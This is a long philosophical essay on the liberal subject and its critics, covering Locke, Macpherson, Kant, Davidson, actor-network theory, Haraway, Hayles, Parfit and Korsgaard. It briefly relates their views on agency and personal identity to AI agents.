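# New materialism, posthumanism and the liberal subject: what the dispute implies for agency in AI systems

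## The liberal subject, from Locke to modern action theory

The liberal subject is a view of the person, found throughout modern philosophy, law and economics, as a bounded, rational individual who owns himself, authors his own acts and answers for them. Various thinkers have attacked this view since the 1960s. Posthumanists deny that reason or free will sets human beings apart from everything else. New materialists add that matter is itself active, and that an act attributed to one person is therefore produced by many bodies, tools and institutions together. Defenders of the older view reply that deciding, planning and answering for a decision all require a single agent.

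The dispute began over human beings, but it now bears on AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. When an agent sends a payment that nobody wanted, it is not obvious whether the program acted, or the company that runs it, or the user, or all of them together.

Critics have assembled the liberal subject from the views of several philosophers, none of whom holds all of them. The parts fit together less well than one might expect.

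### Locke on persons and property

In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke observes that "the same" means different things for different kinds of thing. A lump of matter stops being the same lump when it loses an atom, but an oak stays the same oak from sapling to great tree because one continuous life organises its changing matter. The identity of a man, meaning the human animal, also depends on a continuous life. A person, by contrast, is a being with reason and reflection that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". Consciousness makes such a being the same person over time, so a person extends back exactly as far as he can be conscious of past acts and thoughts as his own.

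Locke tests this with some odd cases. If a prince's soul, with all its memories, moved into a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for the prince's deeds, although everyone else would take him for the cobbler. If two separate consciousnesses used one body, one by day and the other by night, they would be two persons, while a single consciousness that alternated between two bodies would be one person. Consciousness also determines which parts of the body belong to the person. A hand is part of the self while its owner feels heat and cold in it. Once cut off, it is no more a part of him than any other matter, and Locke thought it might even become part of somebody else.

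Locke thought it more probable that people have immaterial souls, but held that personal identity would be the same if they did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some issues in Locke's Philosophy of Mind* adds that, on Locke's view, for all anyone knows, God could just as easily have made suitably arranged matter think. Locke's account of the person therefore insists only on consciousness and leaves fairly open what a person is made of.

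Locke cared about personal identity largely because of blame. He called "person" "a forensic term, appropriating actions and their merit", meaning a term used in judging people, and applied it only to intelligent agents capable of a law, and of happiness and misery. He thought that punishing Socrates awake for what Socrates asleep had thought would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. The drunkard is a harder case, since courts punish him even if he remembers nothing. Locke replied that courts can prove the deed but can't check whether he has forgotten it, and that God will judge him correctly at the Last Judgement. Locke also admitted that a mind might remember someone else's act as its own, and again relied on God, who he trusted would not allow so unjust a mistake. This seems a serious gap in his account, because if a false memory can feel just like a true one, consciousness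 alone can't determine who did what.

The idea of self-ownership comes from Locke's political theory. Locke holds that God gave the earth to everyone in common, so he has to explain how anyone could come to own part of it. In the *Second Treatise* (1689), he answers that "every Man has a Property in his own Person" and therefore in his labour. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak mixes his labour with them and makes them his, as long as he leaves "enough, and as good" for others and takes no more than he can use before it spoils.

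Two passages there are important for the later dispute. In one, Locke lists "the Grass my Horse has bit; the Turfs my Servant has cut" and the ore he has dug himself, and counts all three as his own property. The horse, the servant and the master all did something, but only the master gets the title. In the other, he lists what it takes to make a loaf of bread: the ploughman, the reaper, the thresher and the baker, the people who broke the oxen and felled the timber, then iron, leather, pitch, masts and ropes. New materialists draw up similar lists of people and things that had to work together, but Locke attributes the whole result to human labour and says nature supplied only "the almost worthless Materials".

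### Macpherson's diagnosis

Locke's example of the servant's turfs is consistent with a reading by the Canadian political philosopher C. B. Macpherson in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962). Macpherson argued that seventeenth-century English thinkers saw the individual as "the proprietor of his own person or capacities, owing nothing to society for them". The blog essay *possessive individualism* (2011) quotes this central claim at length.

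Macpherson set the view out in seven propositions, which are roughly as follows. What makes someone human is freedom from dependence on the wills of others, which means freedom from any relation except those he enters voluntarily and in his own interest. He owns his person and his capacities. He can't sell himself outright, but he can sell his capacity to work. Society then consists of a series of market relations. Each person's freedom can rightfully be limited only as far as the same freedom for others requires. The state is a contrivance for protecting property, including each man's property in himself.

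Macpherson meant this as history as much as philosophy. He argued that ownership had come to determine how free more and more men actually were, and that theorists then read the relation of ownership back into human nature. He thought their assumptions matched a real market society, where people sell their labour, rather than a status society, where authority assigns each rank its work and ties workers to the land or to fixed functions. Because the assumptions fitted the society they lived in, readers already shared them, and writers of the time could leave them unstated.

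Macpherson's account fits Locke quite well in part. Locke's *Second Treatise on Civil Government* describes men as naturally free to act without "depending upon the will of any other man", which is very nearly Macpherson's opening proposition. But property in oneself was an older and broader idea. *John Locke's Theory of Property* points out that the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had used it extensively before Locke, and that it served as a definition of personality, covering a man's thoughts and beliefs, which he does not sell as he sells his labour, as well as his body and actions. And when Locke writes in the *Essay* that a person "owns and imputes to itself past actions", "owns" is closer to "admits to" than to "has legal title to". Macpherson seems right about the strand in Locke that lets a man sell his labour, and less right about the strand that makes him accountable. The literary critic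 N. Katherine Hayles nevertheless adopted the ownership strand in 1999 as her account of the liberal subject.

### Kant's autonomy

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) offered a version of the liberal subject that does not involve self-ownership. The central idea of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is autonomy, which literally means giving oneself the law. Take a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price. If he does so because cheating would lose him customers, his rule depends on a desire he happens to have, and without that desire he would have no reason to follow it. Kant calls this heteronomy, taking the law from something other than one's own reason. The shopkeeper acts autonomously when he follows the rule because his own reason requires it. Kant tests a rule by asking whether someone could will that everybody act on it. Borrowing money on a promise one means to break fails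 this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe such promises.

This is very different from doing as one likes, which is what "autonomy" often means in ordinary talk. It is also very different from possessive individualism, since Kant denied in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that a human being is his own property. Kant adds the idea of dignity. Beings who can act on laws of this kind are persons and not things, and nobody may use them merely as a means. Kant meant this to hold for any rational being, human or not, but in practice it sharply separates people from everything else on earth, which is one of the main things posthumanists object to.

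### Davidson on what makes an event an action

Twentieth-century philosophers wanted a more exact account of what makes behaviour an action. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints two papers that provided one.

In the earlier paper, from 1963, Davidson says that a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, which can be any form of wanting, valuing or feeling obliged, and a belief that the action is of that kind. Someone flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on, and Davidson claims that this pair of states causes the flipping. Many philosophers at the time, under Wittgenstein's influence, held that giving a reason only places the act in an intelligible pattern. Davidson answered that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. For example,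 a driver who raises his arm before a turning may know that he ought to signal but be waving to a friend. Davidson thought that the pattern alone could not explain the difference between merely having a reason for an action and acting because of it.

The man at the switch also alerts a prowler without knowing it. Davidson holds that he has still done only one thing, which we can truly describe as flipping the switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room or alerting the prowler. His reason explains what he did under only some of these descriptions.

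In the later paper, from 1971, Davidson uses this to say who counts as an agent. He compares three ways a man might spill his coffee. The man may tip out the cup meaning to spill the coffee, he may tip it out on purpose thinking it holds tea, or somebody may jiggle his hand. The first two spills are his actions and the third is not, because only in the first two did he do something intentionally, even though in the second he didn't mean to spill coffee. So a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. By this test, a naval officer who torpedoes and sinks the *Bismarck*, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, is the agent of the *Bismarck*'s sinking.

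This subject is fairly modest. He makes mistakes, is unaware of much of what he is doing, and sometimes acts against his own best judgement, in which case, Davidson says, he "cannot understand himself". The theory does not require his wants and beliefs to be uncaused. Davidson also conceded that he had not analysed agency itself. He had picked it out by appeal to intention, which he found the more obscure of the two notions.

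The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers agree with him that action and intention belong together. But *Agents and Their Actions* argues that agents don't cause their actions, that some human actions are not intentional under any description, and that there are inanimate agents. The last claim comes from within the same tradition of action theory, so posthumanists are not alone in thinking that something mindless might be an agent.

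### Bounded, source, answerable

The liberal picture of the subject, as critics usually describe it, contains three claims, which they often fail to distinguish. The first is that the subject is bounded, so there is a fact about where he stops and the rest of the world begins. The second is that he is the source of his acts, and the third is that he is answerable for them.

Having a definite body, causing an outcome and being responsible for it don't always go together. A toddler who knocks over a vase has a definite body and caused the vase to break, but nobody holds her responsible in the way they would an adult. An employer may have to answer for a crash that his driver caused. On Locke's account, a person remains answerable even as the matter in his body changes.

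So an argument about the liberal subject has to address the specific claim in dispute. If someone shows that human bodies can't live without bacteria, or that nobody thinks without a language that other people made, that is evidence against a strict boundary around the individual, and rather strong evidence against the idea that the individual owes society nothing. It doesn't show that a liar isn't answerable for the lie. Defenders of the liberal subject are tempted to make the opposite mistake and infer a sealed, self-made individual from the fact that courts need somebody to answer.

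Herbrechter, himself a posthumanist, warns in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* against simply merging individuality with individualism, autonomy and personal freedom, and he holds that human beings keep a special responsibility. A 2018 entry on agency from the online project Critical Posthumanism likewise says that attributing agency more widely does not absolve humans of the environmental damage they have done.

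### Three senses of agency

"Agency" is ambiguous in much the same way, and it helps to separate three senses. The labels are not standard, though each sense is used in the literature.

On a windy evening, a branch falls across a road. In a nearby house, a thermostat switches the heating on. A driver comes round the bend, swerves to miss the branch and hits a parked car.

The branch has efficacy because it made a difference to what happened. If it had fallen on the verge, the parked car would be fine. This is the weakest sense, and it is roughly what the French sociologist Bruno Latour means by an actant. Critical Posthumanism quotes him defining an actant as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others". The political theorist Diana Coole similarly attributes "agentic capacity" to anything able to produce effects and alter the course of events.

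The thermostat has goal-directed agency. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off until the two match. If someone opens a window, it compensates. The branch makes no such adjustments, so if someone drags it off the road, it doesn't come back. The goal may not be the thermostat's own, since a person set the dial, but the thermostat does adjust to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that beings incapable of intentional action can apparently exhibit genuine agency, but a thermostat may well be too simple to qualify.

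The driver has answerable agency. A police officer can ask why he swerved, and he can say that he wanted to miss the branch and thought the verge was empty. That desire and belief together make up a reason in Davidson's sense. The officer can then tell him that he should have been going slower, but this criticism goes beyond Davidson's account. A three-year-old can act for a reason, taking a biscuit because she wants one and believes there are some in the tin, before she is someone who has to justify herself.

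The stronger senses include the weaker ones. The driver, for example, also steers towards a goal and makes a difference. Trouble starts when someone establishes that a thing has efficacy and then concludes, without further argument, that it is answerable. Everyone agrees that the branch helped to cause the crash, but people dispute whether "agency" is the right word for that and what follows from using it.

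### The schools, and how new materialism differs from Marx

Humanism, in this debate, is the view that human beings share a nature, usually reason or free will, that sets them apart and grounds their standing. Antihumanism is the attack on that view by French poststructuralists such as Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. According to Herbrechter's *(Un)Learning to Be Human*, they distrusted humanism's claims to universality and its picture of people as free individuals. Posthumanism extends the attack to the lines between humans, animals and machines, and Herbrechter understands it as coming after humanism rather than after the human. Transhumanism is a separate project that aims to enhance or overcome the human being through technology. New materialism is a family of theories, mostly developed since about 2000, that treat matter as active and agency as relational or distributed.

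That last name can mislead, because Karl Marx was also a materialist. For Marx, "material" refers chiefly to how people produce what they live on, including who works, what tools they use and who owns those tools. In his view, these arrangements shape law, politics and people's ideas about themselves. Macpherson's account of the self-owner as a product of market society resembles this view. But Marx treats human labour as the active party. In *Capital* (1867) he grants that a bee's cells would put many architects to shame, but says that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the structure in his head first.

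New materialists give up that privilege. Critical Posthumanism quotes the historian Jessica Riskin, who writes that the clockwork model of nature of seventeenth-century science "banished from nature all purpose, sentience, and agency". New materialists want to put at least some of it back. The political theorist Jane Bennett credits storms, metals and food with "trajectories, propensities, or tendencies of their own". New materialism and Marxist materialism can overlap, and the title of Coole's article on agentic capacities includes "historical materialism", the usual name for Marx's theory. They differ mostly in what they look for. A Marxist studying a power loom asks who owns it, who works at it and who takes the profit. A new materialist also asks what the cotton, the iron and the steam did that nobody had planned.

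## From the "end of man" to the cyborg, 1966 to 1999

Macpherson had traced the self-owning individual to the market society of seventeenth-century England. In *The Order of Things* (1966), the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault dated "man" even later. He argued that man did not exist before the end of the eighteenth century and might soon vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea".

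Foucault used "man" to mean a figure of knowledge, a being who both conducts the sciences and is studied by them, rather than human beings in general. In what he called the Classical age, from about 1650 to 1800, scholars produced knowledge by arranging things in tables. Naturalists sorted plants by visible features, grammarians analysed how words stand for ideas, and writers on wealth analysed how coins stand for goods. Human beings had a place in such tables as one kind of creature among others, but nobody treated the person who drew up the table as a problem in his own right.

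On Foucault's account, biologists began around 1800 to study life, economists labour and philologists the history of languages. They found that the scholar himself is a living body, works under conditions he did not choose and speaks a language much older than he is. Kant had argued that the limits of the human mind determine what anyone can know. Man therefore had to be both one limited object among many and the basis for knowing any object. Foucault thought this double role was unstable, and expected it to give way as psychoanalysts, anthropologists and linguists explained human conduct by structures people are unaware of.

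This is not quite an argument against the liberal subject. Locke published his account of the person a century before Foucault's man appears, and courts were holding people answerable long before Locke. A concept can also be younger than the thing it describes. People breathed oxygen long before chemists formed the concept of it in the 1770s.

The best defence of Foucault is that people, unlike oxygen, change when others describe and treat them differently. His *Discipline and Punish* (1975) supports this with the history of prisons, schools and barracks, which trained people through timetables, drills and examinations. An inmate who can't tell whether the guard in the tower is watching learns to watch himself. If Foucault is right, institutions helped to produce the self-controlled individual whom liberal theory takes as its starting point. That is weak evidence against answerability, since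 someone taught at school to keep promises can still break one.

Herbrechter, in *Critical Posthumanism*, traces the suspicion of the self among Foucault and other antihumanists back to Darwin, Marx, Nietzsche and Freud. Freud, for example, denied that the conscious ego controls its own thoughts and actions. But most of the forces that these thinkers said shaped the individual were still human, such as languages, classes, institutions and repressed wishes. In the early 1980s, Latour and another French sociologist, Michel Callon, began to add nonhuman things to these forces, including scallops, guns and door closers.

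### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon and Latour's actor-network theory describes science and technology by following how people, animals, instruments and documents become connected. On this view, an actor can do what it does only because of its connections. The best-known case comes from Callon's *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986).

By the early 1970s, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest, in Brittany, and the stock in nearby St Brieuc Bay was shrinking too. At a conference in Brest in 1972, three researchers described a method they had seen in Japan, where scallop larvae anchored themselves to collectors hanging in the sea and grew there, out of reach of predators. Nobody knew whether the French species, *Pecten maximus*, would anchor too.

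Callon divides what the researchers did next into four overlapping "moments", the first of which he calls problematisation. The researchers described everyone else's interests in a way that made those interests depend on the research. In their account, the fishermen wanted a long-term income, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops "wanted" to survive, so all of them needed an answer to the question of how larvae anchor. Callon calls this question an obligatory passage point.

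Next came interessement, which means placing something between an ally and whatever might draw it away. For the larvae, this was a line of fine netted bags that kept starfish out, and for the fishermen's representatives it was graphs showing how far the stock had fallen.

Enrolment, in which each party takes up its role, was hardest with the scallops. The researchers found that larvae anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and within five metres of the sea floor. The larvae developed more slowly on straw or broom, which kept water from circulating properly through the collector. Callon describes these adjustments as negotiations with the scallops.

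In mobilisation, about a hundred larvae came to represent all the scallops in the bay, much as a few delegates represented the fishermen. Callon compares counting anchored larvae with counting votes. By November 1974, the three researchers were speaking for both the scallops and the fishermen in a lecture theatre in Brest.

The alliance did not last. In the following years, the collectors stayed empty. The researchers had moved the scallops from the first successful batch to a protected area on the floor of the bay. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen dredged them up, ignoring the long-term plan that their delegates had supported. Other scientists and the organisations funding the work grew sceptical.

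### The rule of symmetry

Callon told the story this way because of a rule of method. The Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor had required sociologists of science to explain true and false beliefs with the same kinds of cause. Callon thought sociologists who followed Bloor were still inconsistent. They treated nature as uncertain because scientists disagreed about it, but then used class interests or social norms to explain how the disagreement ended, as if sociologists agreed about those interests and norms.

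Callon's own principle of generalised symmetry requires the observer to use one vocabulary for both nature and society. His rule is "not to change registers when we move from the technical to the social aspects". So if fishermen can be "enrolled", scallops can be too, and if the fishermen's disobedience is "dissidence", so is the larvae's failure to anchor. His two other principles are that the observer must not censor what the actors say about society any more than what they say about nature, and must not assume in advance where the boundary between nature and society lies.

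The rule governs description and doesn't imply that scallops and fishermen have the same abilities. Callon grants that an infinite number of vocabularies would satisfy it, and claims only that his account is as valid as any other. The study therefore doesn't show that scallops negotiate as fishermen do, because Callon chose that word before he told the story.

Calling both the fishermen's and the larvae's behaviour "dissidence" also hides a difference between them, which Callon does not deny. On Christmas morning, somebody could have asked the fishermen why they had ignored an agreement made in their name, and they could have defended themselves or apologised. The larvae could not have answered such a question. The study does establish that the scallops had efficacy. The project failed partly because larvae did not anchor, and a history that mentioned only the people would leave that out.

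### The citizen and the gun

In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) set out to "give activity back to objects". The paper later became *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999). His main example is the American argument over gun control. Campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association, the gun owners' lobby, replies that people do. As Latour presents their view, the campaigners think carrying a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. The lobby sees the gun as a neutral tool that only makes a killing quicker.

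Latour thinks both sides start from a person and a thing whose natures are already fixed. He imagines an angry man who wants revenge but is too weak to take it, and who picks up a gun. If the man then does just what he had planned, the gun is only a tool. If the gun's function takes over completely, the man is only its instrument. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new goal appears. The man had only wanted to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. Latour calls this shift in goals translation. He says the gun changes as well, since a gun aimed at somebody is no longer the gun that lay in a drawer.

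The actor is therefore the combination of man and gun, a "citizen-gun". Latour concludes that neither people nor guns kill, and that the actants must share responsibility for the action. He prefers "actant" to "agent" partly because "agent" is an unusual word for a thing. "Actant" also leaves open how large the acting unit is. One could replace the gunman with a class of unemployed loiterers or with his unconscious motive, and the gun with the trade that supplied it or with its spring and firing pin.

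Latour extends the point to every kind of action. "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," he writes, because a bomber cannot fly without runways, fuel and crews. He even attributes purposeful action to institutions and what Foucault called *dispositifs* (arrangements of buildings, rules, equipment and people), rather than to human beings.

Latour wants to stop sorting the world into subjects and objects before looking at how they combine. He rejects the reading that this gives guns minds: "The name of the game is not to extend subjectivity to things". He also allows that one actor may be the prime mover of an action, but not that the prime mover alone explains it.

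The example is a problem for anyone who thinks a person's acts originate entirely within him. What people want depends partly on what they are holding, and Davidson's account of acts in terms of wants and beliefs doesn't explain where the wants came from. But Latour's story still requires the man to come to want a death, while the gun contributes a function. Both helped cause the killing, so they share responsibility for it in that sense. "Responsibility" can also mean having to answer for a killing, and Latour gives no argument that a gun could do that.

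### Who speaks for the scallops?

The British sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected to all this from within the sociology of science. The title of their 1992 paper, *Epistemological chicken*, compares their colleagues to players in a game of chicken, each daring the others to take a more radical position.

Collins and Yearley object that scallops can't tell a sociologist what they did. Callon knew that larvae had anchored, and later that they had not, because marine biologists counted them and reported the numbers. If he accepts their reports, his account of the scallops' part is simply the biologists' account, and he gives scientists back the authority that sociologists of science had spent years questioning. Otherwise, he has to investigate scallops himself, and there is no reason to expect a sociologist to do this better than a marine biologist. Collins and Yearley preferred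 to study the human side of science, where sociologists have some expertise.

Callon and Latour (1992) replied in the same volume with *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*. They understood the charge as bringing back naturalism, which lets nature settle scientific disputes, and technical determinism, which lets machines shape society. They answered that Collins and Yearley assumed a single scale from nature to society, on which any move away from social explanations had to be a move towards natural ones. Callon and Latour wanted to use neither nature nor society as the explanation. They treated both the facts about scallops and the social groups around them as results of the work of connecting people and things.

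On this view, the need for a human spokesman is part of what the sociologist studies, since the dispute at St Brieuc was over who could speak for the scallops. Callon had raised the problem himself in 1986, when he wrote, "To speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak." He added that speaking for beings without language takes far more elaborate equipment than speaking for people.

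This seems to me a partial answer only in the sense that it protects the method and not everything said with it.

The empty nets limited what the biologists could keep saying about *Pecten maximus*, whatever they had hoped, so the scallops affected the project in a way that did not depend entirely on expert opinion. But the researchers supplied all the explanations for the empty nets (water temperature, currents, predators, disease). Callon could not have learned from a net that the larvae had "refused" to enter it. Collins and Yearley are right that a sociologist who goes beyond a nonhuman's effects and describes what it was trying to do is relying on somebody's interpretation.

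### Haraway's cyborg

While Callon and Latour were working on a method, the American feminist theorist and historian of biology Donna Haraway wrote a political essay, "A Manifesto for Cyborgs", which appeared in the journal *Socialist Review* in 1985. A cyborg is a cybernetic organism, part living thing and part machine. Haraway took it from science fiction, but she thought medicine, factory work and modern warfare had already joined people to machines so closely that the word described real life.

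Haraway's cyborg crosses three boundaries. The first is between humans and animals. Haraway thought that by the late twentieth century, language, tool use and social behaviour no longer convincingly separated them. The second is between organisms and machines. Older machines did not move or develop by themselves, but newer ones had blurred the difference between things that design themselves and things that others design. The third is between the physical and the non-physical. Microelectronic devices can seem hardly material because they are tiny and work by invisible signals, but Haraway pointed out that women in Asian factories do the physical work of assembling the chips.

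Haraway was arguing partly with other feminists who had based their politics on a nature that all women share, or on a lost wholeness to which women might return. A cyborg has no such origin, so she used it as a model for alliances between people who choose to work together without claiming to be the same. She did not think cyborgs were innocent, since the military had done much to create them.

Haraway described her essay as an argument for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and for responsibility in their construction". The responsibility matters as much here as the pleasure, which readers tend to remember better. If people draw the line between human and machine, they can be asked why they drew it there and who gains from it. The essay, which Haraway called an ironic political myth, is less help with individual actions, because it offers no test for deciding whether a person and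 the machine attached to her are one agent or two.

### Hayles on what cybernetics left intact

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles returned to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which gave the cyborg its name. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and others founded the field in the 1940s. Hayles argues that it damaged one half of the liberal subject and preserved the other.

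Hayles begins with Macpherson's self-owner, who can tell his own will apart from the wills of others. Cyberneticians described this person, like a machine, as a system that uses information to correct its course. That makes it hard to say where he ends. Hayles discusses the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's question of whether a blind man's stick is part of the man. The stick is outside him if his skin is the boundary, but it belongs to the same system as his hand if the boundary follows the flow of information. A self made up of many such circuits has no obvious owner and no will that is clearly its own. This alarmed Wiener, who valued the independent individual that his science was undermining.

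In 1948, the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how probable that message is among all those that might have been sent. His definition leaves out what the message means and what carries it, so engineers can apply one measure to telegraphs and telephones alike. Hayles argues that people then came to think of information as something that exists apart from any material. Wiener suggested that it was possible in principle to send a human being by telegraph. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that copies a patient's mind into a computer while destroying the brain layer by layer, and he expected the patient to wake up in the machine.

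Hayles then points out that the liberal subject owned his body as he owned other property, and that nobody thought he simply was his body. Someone who regards the mind as a pattern that could run on any suitable machine likewise treats the body as a dispensable possession. This kind of posthumanism, she writes, "continues the liberal tradition rather than disrupts it".

Locke gives Hayles good support, since his prince, who wakes up in a cobbler's body and is still the prince, has much in common with Moravec's patient. But tracing the history of the assumption that minds can change bodies does not refute it. Hayles insists that information always exists in some material form, and that the particular form affects how a creature thinks. Moravec could accept that a mind always needs a body of some kind and still deny that it needs the one it started with. To rule out that position, Hayles would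 have to show that copying loses details the person could not survive without.

In 1999 Hayles herself hoped for a posthumanism that accepted both the mixing of people with machines and the mortality of bodies. Many readers took her book as a call to embrace the posthuman. In Love & Philosophy's *Rethinking Cognition*, a podcast interview, she calls this "a misunderstanding" and says she meant the title with "a healthy dose of irony". The title sounded as if everyone had already become posthuman, which she considers a gross simplification. She also says that "human" has always been a historical construct whose meaning has varied between times and cultures, which is close to Foucault's argument.

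Hayles, who now works on a theory of cognition that includes bacteria and computers, also does not want to discard the liberal subject entirely. In *When We Became Posthuman*, she told Damiani (2025) that liberal humanism had in many ways freed people from serfdom, and that a wage labourer was better off than a serf, but that it had mainly benefited a privileged elite while others lived in servitude and slavery. She would keep the valuable parts and rethink individualism, rationality and free will.

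Even on individualism, Hayles still treats the person as distinct from her surroundings. Human bodies are full of microbes that influence what people do, but when Tolstoy's Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, the microbes die with her, so Hayles concludes that Anna must have made that decision as an individual.

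## Personal identity and the unity of the agent, 1971 to 2011

Hayles takes for granted that Anna Karenina was one person who made one decision. Philosophers in the analytic tradition, the mostly English-speaking one to which Davidson belonged, have argued since the 1970s over what makes anybody one person. Two important papers came out in January 1971. In one, the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity matters much less than people believe. In the other, the American Harry Frankfurt asked how a person differs from other creatures that have desires. Neither appealed to a soul or other inner core, and over the next forty years several philosophers tried to explain what makes someone a single agent without appealing to one either.

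### Parfit's division case

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, took his main case from the philosopher David Wiggins and developed it more fully in 1984. In the later version, Parfit imagines that he is an identical triplet. His body is dying, and so are his two brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Both people who wake up have his character, seem to remember his life and believe they are Parfit.

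People have survived strokes that disabled half the brain, so Parfit assumes that he could survive with either half. He admits that an operation to separate the halves will probably never be possible, because nobody could divide the lower brain without damaging it. Copies of a computer program, by contrast, branch quite easily.

It is hard to say what has happened to Parfit after surgeons transplant both halves of his brain and two people wake. If the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, most people would agree that he had survived, so it would be odd if he died because the second transplant worked too. Perhaps he is only one of the two people, but they are exactly alike when they wake, so nothing about either of them could make this true.

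Or perhaps he is both. Parfit doesn't think this is absurd, because one person might have a divided mind. He imagines being able to disconnect the halves of his brain at will during a maths exam, trying a different method with each half and reuniting them to write up the better answer. He would still be one person. But the two people with his brothers' bodies could live on opposite sides of the world, forget what the other looks like and meet years later as strangers on a tennis court. Saying that one man was playing tennis against himself would stretch the word "person" too far.

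Parfit concludes that the best description of division is that he is neither of the two resulting people. Although this sounds like death, he thinks it would be about as good as ordinary survival, because his relation to each of them is exactly what it would have been if only one transplant had succeeded, and in that case he would have survived. He compares someone who dreads division to a man who regards taking a drug that doubles his years of life as death. Division also provides extra years, except that they run at the same time.

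In Parfit's (1993) later version of the argument, one person can't be identical with two different people, but what matters in survival can hold between one person and two, so identity can't be what matters.

Parfit holds that psychological connection is what matters. He distinguishes direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from the overlapping chains that these links form. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was ten but still remember being forty, when she could remember being ten. Direct links come in degrees and weaken with time, so Parfit thinks survival can also be a matter of degree.

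Parfit uses a wider concept, q-memory, to describe memory without assuming identity. Someone q-remembers an experience if he seems to remember it, somebody had it, and his apparent memory depends on that experience in the way an ordinary memory does. This solves part of Locke's problem with false memories, because an apparent memory of something that never happened isn't a q-memory. But a man who q-remembers committing a theft still has to find out whether he was the thief.

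This all rests on a view that Parfit calls Reductionism. On this view, a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events, much as a nation's existence consists in citizens living together on a territory. Someone who knows what every member of the French Socialist Party did after it split in 1881 may still ask whether the old party survived as one of the new ones, but there may be nothing left to find out. Parfit thinks the same can be true when we ask whether a person has survived.

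The American philosopher David Lewis tried to keep identity important by arguing that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Parfit answered that, before the operation, each of these people had the same psychological link to the other's future as to his own, so the link could still hold without identity.

If Parfit is right, there need not always be a fact about where one person stops and another begins, which undermines the claim that the subject is bounded. Answerability is a separate matter. If Parfit robbed a bank the week before the operation, neither of the people who wake up is strictly the robber. But Sebo (2015), in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that someone can be complicit in, criticisable for or liable for a past act without being the agent who did it. He models this on the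 ways people are responsible for what others do.

### Korsgaard's reply

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard replies to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). She supposes he has shown that there is no deep sense in which she is the same subject as the person who will later occupy her body, but argues that she still has practical reasons to regard herself as one agent.

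Korsgaard begins with a person at a single moment. A woman reading an article may also be tapping her foot, feeling thirsty and worrying about her job. Hume called such a collection of experiences a bundle. Parfit had mostly asked what connects a person to her future, but Korsgaard thinks that what makes this bundle one person now is just as puzzling.

Part of Korsgaard's answer is that the woman has only one body. Korsgaard cites patients whose surgeons have cut the nerves between the two halves of the brain. One such man reached out to hug his wife, and his other hand tried to push her away. If the two halves kept moving the limbs in conflicting ways, neither action would get done. A person can read and tap her foot at the same time, but she can't both go to work and stay in bed, so the conflict has to end somehow.

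The rest of Korsgaard's answer concerns how people decide. Someone wondering whether to get up usually asks which desire she has better reason to act on, rather than waiting to see which is stronger. Korsgaard says that when you decide this way, it is "as if there were something over and above all your desires". The person deciding must treat some principle or way of choosing as her own. Korsgaard calls this being a law to oneself, which is Kant's autonomy, and does not think it requires a separate self behind the desires.

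The same reasoning applies over time. A persisting body could in principle house a series of short-lived agents, but Korsgaard rules this out, writing that "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She argues that most of the things people care about take years. Nobody can have a career or a friendship in an instant, and even a trivial action extends a little into the future.

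Korsgaard therefore prefers to compare a person to a state rather than to a nation. A nation, in her sense, is a group with a shared history and traditions. It becomes a state when its members adopt a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning together. A group that shares a territory badly needs a state, though nobody has to believe that the state is some further thing beneath the citizens. Korsgaard thinks the need is even more urgent for the many psychological functions that share a body.

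Korsgaard also gives some of Parfit's psychological links more weight than others. If a surgeon secretly alters a coward's brain so that he becomes brave, something from outside has changed him. If the coward asks for the operation because he sincerely wants to be brave, he has changed himself, and she thinks he may remain the same person however different he becomes.

Korsgaard's view suggests that Parfit's two brothers would be two agents after the operation, since they would have two bodies and two lives. She similarly says that several copies of one person existing at once would not be a single person, because they would not necessarily lead a common life.

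The argument from the body is weaker than it first looks, because it shows that conflicts between motives have to end but not that anybody decides them. Two dogs pulling on one lead also end up going in one direction, though neither has decided on it. Korsgaard grants that the strongest desire may in fact win, and claims only that people can't think of their choice that way while they are making it. A critic might then call the single self a useful illusion. Korsgaard replies that this objection assumes the point of view from which scientists explain behaviour has more authority than the one from which people choose, which is the claim she disputes.

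That is a reasonable answer to someone who says science has shown that there are no agents. It is less useful for determining whether a particular thing, such as a hospital or a company, is one agent, because asking how a thing must regard itself when it makes decisions helps only if we already know that it makes them.

### Desires about desires, and plans

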